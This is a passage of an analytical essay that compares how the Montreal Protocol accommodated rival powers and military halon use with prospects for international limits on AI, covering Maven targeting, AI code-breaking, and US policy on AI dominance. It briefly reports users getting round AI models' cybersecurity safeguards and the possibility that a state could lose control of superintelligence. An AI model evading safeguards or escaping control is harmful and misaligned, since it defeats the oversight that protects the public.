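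Military demand had once been larger, but it was small by the time exemptions mattered. RAND's *Energy effects of ending the Department of Defense's use of chemicals* calls the Pentagon the largest American user of ozone-depleting substances, and for CFC-113 the military share was very large. Demand shrank as substitutes arrived for ordinary uses such as cleaning circuit boards, which left a core of special cases. With halon, civilian users dominated from the start. Telecommunications and computer rooms accounted for about 65 percent of annual halon 1301 use in the early 1990s, and they could switch to other systems. As civilian owners removed their halon, it became available to users who could not switch.

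The size of the stocks also limited the harm. Once production stopped, each discharge of a tank's fire extinguisher left less halon to release later, and governments could estimate the most damage the remaining halon could do, however freely armies used it. A limit on use would have changed only when the halon was emitted. Preventing the emissions altogether would have required destroying the gas, and a government that destroyed its stock might later have had to ask for new production.

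The ozone treaty could make room for military needs mainly because one country's exemption did not endanger another, which may not be true of military exemptions in an AI treaty. In 1998, the year before Poland joined NATO, a meeting of parties that included Russia endorsed the solvent for Polish torpedoes. The 1.7 tonnes of cleaning fluid did not make the torpedoes faster or more numerous, and if the parties had refused, Poland would probably have bought a costlier cleaner rather than disarmed. To get the exemption, a government also had to tell an international panel what it needed the chemical for, how much it wanted and for how long, but a rival who read that application would have learned almost nothing about how to defeat it in a war.

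## How the United States led the ozone talks and why its rivals joined

The United States pressed for deeper cuts in CFCs than any other large producer did. Yet three months before the signing in Montreal, much of the Reagan administration wanted to soften the American position. The President settled the dispute in June 1987. The surviving papers show which departments backed which course, so it is possible to test the second step of the argument, that the strongest state wanted the ozone treaty.

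The United States first tried to lead by example, banning CFCs from most spray cans in 1978. According to *The Battle of Montreal* (Militello, 2019), the ban held world emissions level for a few years, but other uses kept growing and consumption was rising again by the early 1980s. The European Community, several of whose members opposed international rules, became the largest producer. Further progress required binding the other producers, and there were not many of them. In papers that Benedick attached to *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1987), State Department officials wrote that the United States, Japan and the European Community accounted for about 90 percent of world production and consumption.

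### Why Washington wanted a treaty

In November 1986 the State Department authorised its negotiators to seek a freeze on emissions of the most damaging chemicals, followed by scheduled cuts until only uses without a commercial substitute remained. Regular scientific reviews could change the timetable. ADST's *From Domestic Pains to Global Gains*, a profile of the American diplomat Suzanne Butcher, gives the target as a 95 percent cut.

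American law was one reason for this ambition. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to regulate any substance reasonably expected to harm the stratosphere and so endanger public health. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the agency, and the settlement required the EPA to propose a decision on further CFC controls in 1987. Congress also pressed for cuts. In June 1987 the Senate voted 80 to 2 for a resolution calling for an automatic cut of at least half, and bills in both houses would have cut American use by up to 95 percent whatever other countries did.

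The United States had a strong interest in a treaty because its own courts and legislators were about to restrict its industry anyway, and a treaty would at least impose controls on American companies' foreign competitors as well. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, the main industry group, dropped its total opposition to controls in September 1986 and said governments should consider a global limit on the growth of CFC production capacity. Butcher had concluded that only an agreement putting all countries on the same footing might win industry over.

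### The June 1987 memorandum

Early in 1987 officials in several departments began to question the science again and to warn of the cost. The best known, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel, suggested that summer that the government could deal with ozone loss by advising people to wear hats and dark glasses. The dispute went to the Domestic Policy Council, a cabinet committee under Attorney General Edwin Meese.

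On 1 June the Secretary of State, George Shultz, wrote to Meese that a few agencies were in effect reopening the whole negotiation. Shultz warned that a retreat would embarrass the country and could lead to unilateral controls, which would be the worst outcome for American industry. If other departments had compelling objections, he wanted the President to decide. Meese replied the next day that the whole cabinet should be heard. The National Security Archive (2024), a research group that published many of the papers, concludes that Meese was probably on Hodel's side.

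The Council then sent Reagan a memorandum on ten issues. Its members agreed on several, including a freeze at 1986 levels for both CFCs and halons. They disagreed about the cuts that would follow, especially whether these should be automatic. An automatic cut would happen on schedule unless two-thirds of the parties voted to stop it. Under the main alternative, the same percentage cut would happen only if a majority voted for it after a scientific review. Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, argued that firm dates would give companies a powerful incentive to develop substitutes.

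The Domestic Policy Council set out the agencies' positions, and Reagan initialed his choices:

| Option | First cut (20 percent) | Further cut (30 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic unless two-thirds of the parties vote to stop it | State, EPA, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, Council on Environmental Quality, Trade Representative; also Defense and Commerce, except for CFC-113 | State, EPA |
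| Only if a majority of the parties votes for it | Interior | Defense, Justice, Energy, Health and Human Services, Council on Environmental Quality, Trade Representative |
| No cut scheduled for now | Office of Science and Technology Policy | Interior, Commerce, Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Reagan's choice | Automatic | Automatic |

The Pentagon was not among the treaty's main opponents. It accepted an automatic first cut for every CFC except the solvent CFC-113, which had defence uses with no available substitute. It also wanted the parties to vote before the further cut took effect, which would have given it another chance to object if substitutes had not been found.

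These worries are about supply. The memorandum does not suggest that the treaty would help Soviet forces at the expense of American ones. Its comparison of the United States with its competitors is commercial: American businesses would suffer in world markets if the country made cuts alone. The memorandum is only a short list of options, and someone at the Pentagon may have raised the military balance elsewhere. But Hodel's allies were looking hard for objections, and if they had believed that the treaty would weaken the country against the Soviet Union, they would have had a much stronger objection than the cost of refrigerants.

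Reagan sided with two agencies against nine on the further cut. The White House (1987) instructions of 25 June listed CFC-113 with the other CFCs and made no exception for defence, and the treaty applied both cuts to CFC-113. The treaty was more favourable to the Pentagon on halons, which it froze but did not reduce. In May, a White House working group had noted support for this approach because of halons' defence uses.

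Reagan also decided not to seek credit for the 1978 US spray-can ban, although Hodel's Interior Department and two White House offices wanted him to. Other governments had already rejected the idea because Americans were still the largest consumers of CFCs, and the State Department expected it to stall the talks. The National Security Archive says Reagan refused every option that Interior supported. That is a slight overstatement. Hodel lost completely on the cuts, but Interior also backed the trade restrictions that Reagan approved.

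Nobody has fully explained the decision. Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June, after a meeting with the Council, that he did not yet have the answers, but by 24 June he had decided. The Council of Economic Advisers had estimated that the benefits of the freeze and first cut were about 100 times their cost, and that the further cut also seemed justified. Benedick later gave most of the credit to Shultz's personal intervention. According to TIME, Shultz thought the President's skin surgery and love of the outdoors may have helped him see what was at stake.

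The second step of the argument still holds, with a qualification. The strongest state did want the treaty, in that its President chose a strong position and its negotiators pursued it. But the parts of its government did not all agree on what the national interest was. A less persuasive Secretary of State or a weaker Clean Air Act might have led to different instructions for the negotiators.

### How the United States moved other governments

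By June 1987 delegates were negotiating over a text that their chairman had based on the structure the Americans proposed: a freeze, cuts on fixed dates, and scientific reviews. Governments that disliked the plan could argue about dates and percentages within that structure. Well before the talks, the United States had also instructed its embassies to explain its position. Benedick reported that West Germany and Japan had begun to rethink their positions after hearing from senior Americans, and that both were now asking whether the United States was changing its mind.

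The prospect of American domestic controls was a stronger argument for an international agreement in Washington than in Brussels. As Militello explains, European companies expected to gain if the talks failed and American law restricted only their American competitors. Another idea in Congress, restricting trade with countries that refused to share the burden, was a greater threat to Europeans.

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer Final Act* (1987) also required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. The parties would then list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those too, unless they objected to the list. They agreed to study whether to restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics.

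Robert Reinstein, a US trade official who negotiated these articles, explains their purpose in an interview published by ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats. A refrigerator maker in a country outside the treaty could keep using cheap CFCs and undersell companies that had switched to costlier substitutes. Closing the large markets to its refrigerators would remove this advantage of staying out. Reinstein had South Korea particularly in mind. Advocates of limits on AI often want to copy these trade restrictions, which depended on the countries making the rules also being the markets that exporters could not afford to lose.

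The Americans did not get everything they wanted. The European Community proposed to limit only production, while the United States wanted to limit consumption. The difference mattered because Europe exported about 40 percent of its output. Under a production limit, European companies could have supplied their home market by exporting less, leaving importing countries with the shortage.

Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise in which the treaty would limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose it, so they asked a Swedish negotiator, Ingrid Kokeras, to do so. The EPA, which had fought hardest for a strong treaty, opposed the compromise until the final week in Montreal.

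In that last stage the United States even put the treaty at some risk. The Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Move May Stall Ozone-Layer Treaty* that it proposed a rule letting any country that made at least 10 percent of the world's CFCs block the treaty from taking effect. American officials wanted to protect their companies from competitors in countries that stayed outside the treaty. The Soviet Union supported the proposal, while Canada, France, Australia, New Zealand and several Scandinavian countries opposed it. The conference settled on a lower threshold, requiring ratification by at least eleven parties with two-thirds of world consumption.

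UNEP had worked to make ozone an international issue since 1977, and it organised the negotiations. Canada, Norway, Sweden, Finland and Switzerland formed the Toronto Group in 1983 to press for controls, and the United States joined them only late that year. Militello credits UNEP's energetic leadership as well as that of the United States.

*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) gives more weight to a cross-border network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials. Its members influenced the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, and so changed the conditions in which other governments and companies made their choices. This account is compatible with American leadership and helps explain it, but it also means that counting only governments leaves out some of the people who mattered most.

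The 1987 talks would probably have produced some treaty even if Reagan had sided with Hodel. The European Community had by then proposed a freeze and an automatic 20 percent cut, and had agreed to consider a further 30 percent. American persistence most plausibly secured the further 30 percent cut. This second cut was important because, Shultz believed, industry could meet the first with existing products and methods but would need new chemicals for the second. Under the final text, the second cut would apply unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with two-thirds of the parties' total consumption, decided otherwise. The United States accounted for about a third of world consumption, so it could come close to blocking such a decision by itself.

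### Why the Soviet Union signed

The Soviet Union joined the ozone treaty even though its main enemy, the United States, was promoting it. In 1987 the two countries still had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other, but that hostility was not enough to prevent agreement.

Soviet negotiators at first wanted to control only two CFCs, and they later opposed large reductions. But Japan and the European Community had taken much the same positions, and Japan and most of the Community's members were American allies. The Soviet government's particular concern, according to ADST's profile of Butcher, was to leave room for factories it had already planned.

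Article 2(6) of the treaty allowed this. A country outside the developing group could add the output of unfinished factories to its 1986 production, the baseline for later cuts. It had to have started building the factories, or signed contracts for them, before 16 September 1987, and to have provided for them in its legislation before 1 January 1987. It also had to finish them by the end of 1990, and the new output could not raise its annual consumption above half a kilogram per person.

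Suppose a country made 100 units of CFCs in 1986 and was building a factory that would make another 20. Its baseline would become 120, so a 50% cut would let it make 60 units instead of 50. The treaty article does not name the Soviet Union, but when delegates adopted the treaty, the Los Angeles Times reported in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* that the Soviets would be able to complete their plants.

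Even then, the Soviet delegation did not sign in Montreal. It said the text seemed ready for signature, but it wanted a provision letting countries honour earlier trade commitments, and amendments to suit countries with different needs. The Soviet Union signed on 29 December 1987, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*, three weeks after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the missile treaty. It ratified the protocol in November 1988, about seven months after the United States.

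The two governments came closest to a military negotiation over halons, which are used in fire extinguishers. Reinstein recalls that the Soviets, otherwise rather quiet, were very concerned to keep halons in their military aircraft, and that the Americans shared this interest. The US Air Force attended the Montreal talks as an observer. In an arms race, each side would have wanted tight limits on the other's equipment, but in Montreal each was willing to let the other keep using halons if it could do the same.

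The Soviet Union signed the treaty, but Russia later missed the deadline for ending CFC production, while its economy was collapsing. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence that a rival would accept the treaty's limits, but much weaker evidence that it would always keep to them.

### China and the promise of money

China took part in the Montreal conference but did not sign. Beyond the ten-year delay, the treaty offered developing countries only a general promise to help them obtain aid and technology. DuPont expected substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. If it joined, a poor country where few households yet owned a refrigerator would have to use these more expensive chemicals to get the refrigeration that richer countries already had.

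The existing members could not easily do without China. At the London meeting of June 1990, Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, said that two of the industrialising countries still outside the treaty, evidently China and India, contained over a third of humanity. He argued that such countries needed incentives to skip the CFC stage of development. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that governments agreed to create the treaty's fund for poorer countries. Britain offered at least $9 million over three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. Another large donor accepted the fund on condition that it created no new bureaucracy and set no precedent for other negotiations.

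China announced in London that it intended to join. The fund began work in January 1991, and China deposited its accession on 14 June. Its delegate told the next meeting that China had declared its intention against the background of the London agreement, which tightened the controls and provided financial support for developing countries. According to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), China's membership meant raising the fund to $200 million for its first three years. India joined a year later.

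A leading state can also pay others to join, though in this case many governments shared the cost. In 1991, two years after the United States suspended arms sales to China over the Tiananmen killings, industrialised countries were offering to help modernise Chinese factories. They could do so because CFC-free Chinese refrigerators threatened no one. China was also much less powerful than the United States at the time, so its accession is weaker evidence that rivals can cooperate than the Soviet signature is.

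### The agreement on HFCs

By the 2010s China was a much more serious rival to the United States, and the two countries disagreed over HFCs, climate-warming chemicals that many industries had adopted to replace CFCs. The United States, Canada, Mexico and Micronesia proposed to phase HFCs down under the Montreal Protocol. China, joined by India and Brazil, blocked the start of negotiations, as Dialogue Earth reported at the time. China argued that HFCs belonged under the climate treaty.

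In June 2013 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to work with each other and with other countries to phase down HFCs through the protocol's institutions. They set no quotas or dates, and governments took three more years to negotiate them. In October 2016 the parties to the protocol adopted an amendment in Kigali with binding schedules, which start later for China and most other developing countries than for industrialised ones.

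In October 2022, the United States ratified the Kigali Amendment, which limits HFCs, and restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Rivalry with China alone cannot explain both decisions. Cost and timing partly explain the difference, since companies already had substitutes for many uses of HFCs and American manufacturers wanted to sell them. But the United States also restricted chips because it believed that better computers would make China dangerous, and it had no reason to fear the same of better refrigerants.

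## What military and strategic advantage AI gives a state

The fear that better computers would make China dangerous depends on the third step of the argument, that advanced AI decides national power. People who believe this may have quite different advantages in mind. AI can help armed forces find and hit targets. It can help a state break into computers and read coded messages. It may also make an economy grow faster and so pay for stronger forces. Some people think the first country to build systems that outperform humans at nearly everything would dominate all the others. There is already evidence from real use for the battlefield and cyber advantages, while the last two rest mainly on forecasts and theory.

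### Targeting, planning and drones

The Pentagon's best-known AI tool for war is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It combines intelligence from many sources and, RTÉ reports, includes Claude, the language model of the American company Anthropic. In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons to attack them, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. RTÉ quotes Admiral Brad Cooper as saying that AI could do in seconds work that once took hours or days, and that humans would always make the final decision to shoot.

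CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. The White House says American forces struck over 13,000 in the first 38 days. These figures are a poor measure of what the software contributed, because the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how long officers have spent planning. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how well Maven had performed.

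The rapid strikes did not win the war. The first day's attacks killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, but nearly nine months later Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed. One of them, Steven Feldstein, now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks leaders mistook the speed and scale of strikes for military victory.

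It is also unclear whether AI makes strikes more accurate. On the first day, a bomb hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. The Arms Control Association cites a New York Times report that American investigators had found the United States responsible. This doesn't prove that Maven selected the school, but it shows that a faster process can still lead to terrible mistakes. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined earlier American experiments with AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that they reduced harm to civilians.

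Drones offer a clearer case of military advantage, though some use little AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist James Fearon credits early use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine hold off Russia. By Dasdan's account, Russia and Ukraine each went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Dasdan takes this as proof that competition overwhelms restraint, but it also shows that an enemy can quickly copy a successful weapon, so the advantage can be short-lived.

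Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers once both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground. The danger is the period when only one side has it. China, for example, might use it to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could respond by moving more of its missiles onto submarines and mobile launchers, but that would take time.

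Battlefield AI therefore has strategic value as well as military usefulness. An Iranian equivalent of Maven would put American ships and bases in more danger, whereas better fire extinguishers in Iranian tanks would hardly affect them. But the Iran war provides little evidence that such systems decide who wins.

### Breaking into computers

In June 2026 Mark Warner, vice chair of the US Senate Intelligence Committee, described a test of Anthropic's AI model Mythos against the classified systems of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking and eavesdropping agency. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the agency's head had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of them within hours. When the quotation spread online as a story that Mythos had "hacked the NSA", the journalist who first reported it explained that the agency had authorised the test and had paired Mythos with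 other tools. Warner's account is second-hand, and nobody has independently confirmed it, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

Companies have also restricted their own products because of the products' capabilities. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. It planned to release the model broadly but limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

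An attacker can use a flaw in an enemy's computer only until the enemy finds and repairs it. The same AI model can help either side find the flaw, so lead time matters a great deal. Fearon thinks a state's conventional forces would gain greatly, at least in the short run, if it could close every gap in its own networks while disabling its rival's communications. If both sides had similar tools, war might become slightly less likely, because commanders who couldn't be sure their own systems were free of intruders would have less confidence in any complicated attack.

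So far no company has kept such a capability to itself for long. By August 2026, Defense One (2026) was describing a growing number of models with similar capabilities from Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers.

### The cryptographic discoveries of 2026

Encryption protects bank payments, private messages and military orders. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve, so a system that is good at mathematics may also be good at breaking codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that the company's researchers had used Mythos to find better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers, and on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither discovery affected any system in use.

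At that point AI code-breaking seemed mainly to help defenders. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already replacing older encryption with "post-quantum" methods and AI could expose the bad candidates before anyone depended on them.

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency.

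Three days before the joint statement, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had reported to the government discoveries affecting some encryption systems in use. The NSA also urged operators of the most sensitive military and classified networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

The government had meanwhile been trying to slow the research. According to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, at least three companies had told officials they were progressing much faster than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal the work.

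Accounts of the pause differ. A Reuters report published by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the NSA's request. One of them said Anthropic paused in October. VandeHei was not sure that every company had complied. In their joint statement, the two companies do not mention a pause. They say they have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027.

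According to the Reuters report, the NSA is also considering lasting rules. These might require people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and might give the agency a first look at any significant discovery. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding.

The NSA has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A state that learns to break a code next year may be able to read messages it recorded this year, even if its rival has since changed codes. The first state to break a code gets most of the benefit, because potential victims will switch to a safer one once they know about the weakness.

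The NSA breaks codes and wanted to control the discoveries rather than give them up, so the request to pause is not an example of restraint between rivals. Even so, the episode shows how much a one-sided pause can set back the side that pauses. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, since "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

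### Economic growth and military strength

Before nuclear weapons, a country's ability to defend itself depended heavily on the size of its economy, which determined how many soldiers, tanks and aircraft it could afford. AI could therefore change the balance of power even if no military used it, by making one country's economy grow much faster than another's.

Many researchers think AI could greatly speed up technological progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts. More than half of the participants saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans on most tasks.

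Others expect the benefits to arrive slowly. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more from spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, through the whole economy than from inventing them first. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it spread new machine-making methods across many industries, even though Germany led in chemistry. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform economies over decades, because people, organisations and laws change slowly. They expect particular caution where mistakes could kill.

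Maven is some evidence against that last expectation. Choosing bombing targets is as dangerous a use as any, yet a Pentagon official said in September 2026 that more than 100,000 personnel use the system (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). But the Pentagon began the project in 2017, so reaching that number took about nine years. Armed forces at war may also accept risks that a hospital or an airline would refuse, so Maven is weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

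Fearon also expects delay because, even if an AI system designed a brilliant drone swarm, people would still have to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions and train units to use it. Fearon suspects that the greatest military gains will go to the state that best uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient, a task that depends as much on the state's politics and organisation as on its software.

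The value of an economic lead also depends on how quickly a rival adopts the same technology. Suppose two economies of equal size are each growing at 2 percent a year, and AI raises growth in one of them to 5 percent. After ten years, that economy will be about a third larger than the other. But if the second country adopts the same systems one year after the first and gets the same growth from them, the gap will stay at about 3 percent.

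China's models appear to be close behind American ones. Some estimates put the gap at 90 days, while commentary quoted by Security Affairs puts it at about a year. In September 2026 the NSA and two other agencies warned that Chinese companies were "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. But factories and offices still have to adopt a copied model. If Ding is right, China could have slightly weaker models and still gain more from AI than the United States, or the reverse.

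### Whether the first to superintelligence would dominate

Those who expect a decisive lead think that AI will speed up its own development, breaking the usual pattern in which rivals copy an invention and catch up. AI systems already do much of the programming at AI companies. If they take over the research as well, each generation could help build a better one sooner. The result might be superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that continued growth in AI without an agreement to slow down would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade.

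At that speed, small leads would matter. A lead of 90 days would be worth about two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and a one-year lead would be worth ten. On this reasoning, the commentary in Security Affairs says that America's advantage "could become unassailable" if its companies build models that improve themselves. Some writers go further and argue that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world. It might, for instance, make a rival's nuclear weapons useless by locating all of the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a perfect missile defence.

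Fearon doubts that any AI could enable a state to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A nuclear-armed state is safe from conquest because it can destroy an invader's cities even while losing on the battlefield. That is why North Korea, with a tiny economy, is quite secure against a US invasion. To remove that protection, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the defender's nuclear weapons in one surprise attack or intercept nearly all of those the defender launched.

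A surprise attack would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right, and nobody could rehearse it realistically. Even if it had only 100 independent steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, the attack would have only about a 37 percent chance of success. The defender could lower the odds further with decoys, hidden weapons and bombers kept in the air. If missile defence meant a state could no longer rely on its missiles, it might smuggle bombs into its enemy's cities instead. Fearon concedes that an AI capable of controlling the minds of leaders and generals would defeat these measures, but he considers the idea fanciful.

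In September 2025, Fearon expected that states could make their nuclear command messages impenetrable, for example by combining high-level encryption with random codes printed on paper. The weaknesses found in 2026 make older encryption less reassuring, but printed codes do not depend on the same mathematics, and the new post-quantum standards are unaffected.

Fearon assumes that superintelligence may arrive and asks what it still could not do, so rapid progress in AI does not refute the main argument. Forecasts about timing have held up less well. Participants in the 2023 survey gave AI a 50 percent chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, but Rendall and colleagues note that many experts now expect such systems within a decade.

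Still, the nuclear argument applies only to some countries and some territory. Fearon accepts that a state with better AI might defeat an opponent that has no nuclear weapons, or seize land that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. It might also gain a temporary advantage if its rival needed years to build countermeasures.

Rendall and colleagues raise the separate possibility that the first state to build superintelligence might lose control of it, in which case no government would gain the advantage. They also cite analysts who think espionage would quickly erase any lead.

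AI therefore seems unlikely to give a state a lasting ability to dictate to nuclear-armed rivals, although self-improving AI could prove this wrong. A temporary lead that matters in a regional war or in espionage is much more plausible, and the discoveries in cryptography came close to providing one.

### How AI differs from halons

Hardly anyone seems to have worried about the Soviet Union's lead of about nine years in halon systems for tanks, but most American officials would be very worried if China were that far ahead in AI.

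An army needs only a limited amount of halon for its tanks, but it can never have enough AI. A model that finds flaws a rival's models miss, or finds them a month sooner, can be worth more than many copies of an older model. Governments have therefore treated the two technologies differently. The original American halon research became public, whereas the NSA now wants to see AI discoveries in cryptography before anyone else.

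Both civilians and soldiers used halons, the ozone-depleting chemicals in some fire extinguishers, just as both now use AI. But improving civilian fire extinguishers did not help an army find targets. Claude writes software for businesses and is also part of Maven, a targeting system used by the American military, so an improvement Anthropic makes for ordinary customers may also improve American targeting. A limit meant only for commercial AI could therefore weaken an army.

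### What governments believe about AI

The third step of the argument depends only on what governments believe about AI, and they can't measure AI with much confidence. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes from a long period in which states are unsure what their rivals have, and Karl Mueller distinguishes what AI can do from what leaders think it can do. Even if no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government might attack first if it feared its rival was about to gain that ability. The same fear could lead it to reject a limit on AI, because it would expect to lose everything if its rival cheated.

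Some of the strongest claims come from people with something to sell. At a Palantir event, a speaker quoted by Al-Monitor described "a have, have-not world" and said that a system that cut the time needed to find and strike a target from hours to seconds made an adversary obsolete. But Iran, which had no comparable system, was still fighting months later. Officials' actions are better evidence of what they believe. The NSA asked leading American companies to stop a line of research even though Chinese companies could continue it. Accepting that disadvantage makes sense only if the agency thought the discoveries were very valuable or very dangerous.

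This is good evidence that officials attach great strategic value to code-breaking, but not that they expect AI as a whole to determine which countries are powerful. Governments may also disagree about this. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If more wars went like the one in Iran, or AI raised growth only slowly, governments might come to see AI as one useful technology among many, and would then have less reason to refuse limits.

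## American and Chinese policy on leading in AI

The second step of the argument is that the strongest state pushed for limits on ozone-depleting chemicals in the 1980s, whereas no such state is pushing for limits on AI now. American policy since January 2025 mostly supports this. The US government's declared aim is to stay ahead in AI, and in September 2026 President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he wanted to keep the American lead. China also wants to lead, though its government talks more readily about international rules.

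### What Washington says and does

Soon after taking office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight and made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's dominance in AI. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety (Dodge and Hochberg, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, 2026).

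The White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), the AI Action Plan published that July, opens with a statement by Trump that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to a passage of the plan quoted in Asia Times, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. American officials want to shape the rules and expect to do so by getting other countries to build on American chips and models, which does not require limiting American companies. In the announcement from the White House (2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the race "non-negotiable", whereas in 1987 Secretary of State George Shultz had pressed hardest for a treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals.

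The Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, goes further in its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum dated 9 January 2026. The memorandum orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system does what people want. The forces must receive new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and contracts must allow "any lawful use". One of the strategy's seven priority projects is to develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Memoranda like this are partly exhortation, and large departments often miss such deadlines, but it is hard to imagine the Pentagon issuing a similar one about halon in 1987.

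Trump gave his own view most fully in September 2026. On the 12th Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down together and accept outside scrutiny. He also wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. The next day Trump acknowledged that AI needed some regulation but proposed none, and said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two weeks later, after a summit with President Xi Jinping, he said China wanted to stop American progress. He wanted to keep the two countries' efforts apart because "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI*). He also likened fears about AI to global warming, which he calls a hoax (Al Jazeera staff, 2026, *Trump rejects combining US-China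 AI efforts*).

The Trump administration does restrain American AI when it sees a threat to American security. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that let companies decide whether the government would review their new models, but in the same month the government banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). According to press reports in December, the NSA also asked leading AI companies to pause their cryptographic research. In each case Washington acted alone and could lift the restriction at any time, which would be harder under a treaty.

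### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The controls are meant to slow Chinese companies, because developers need very large numbers of chips to train and run advanced AI.

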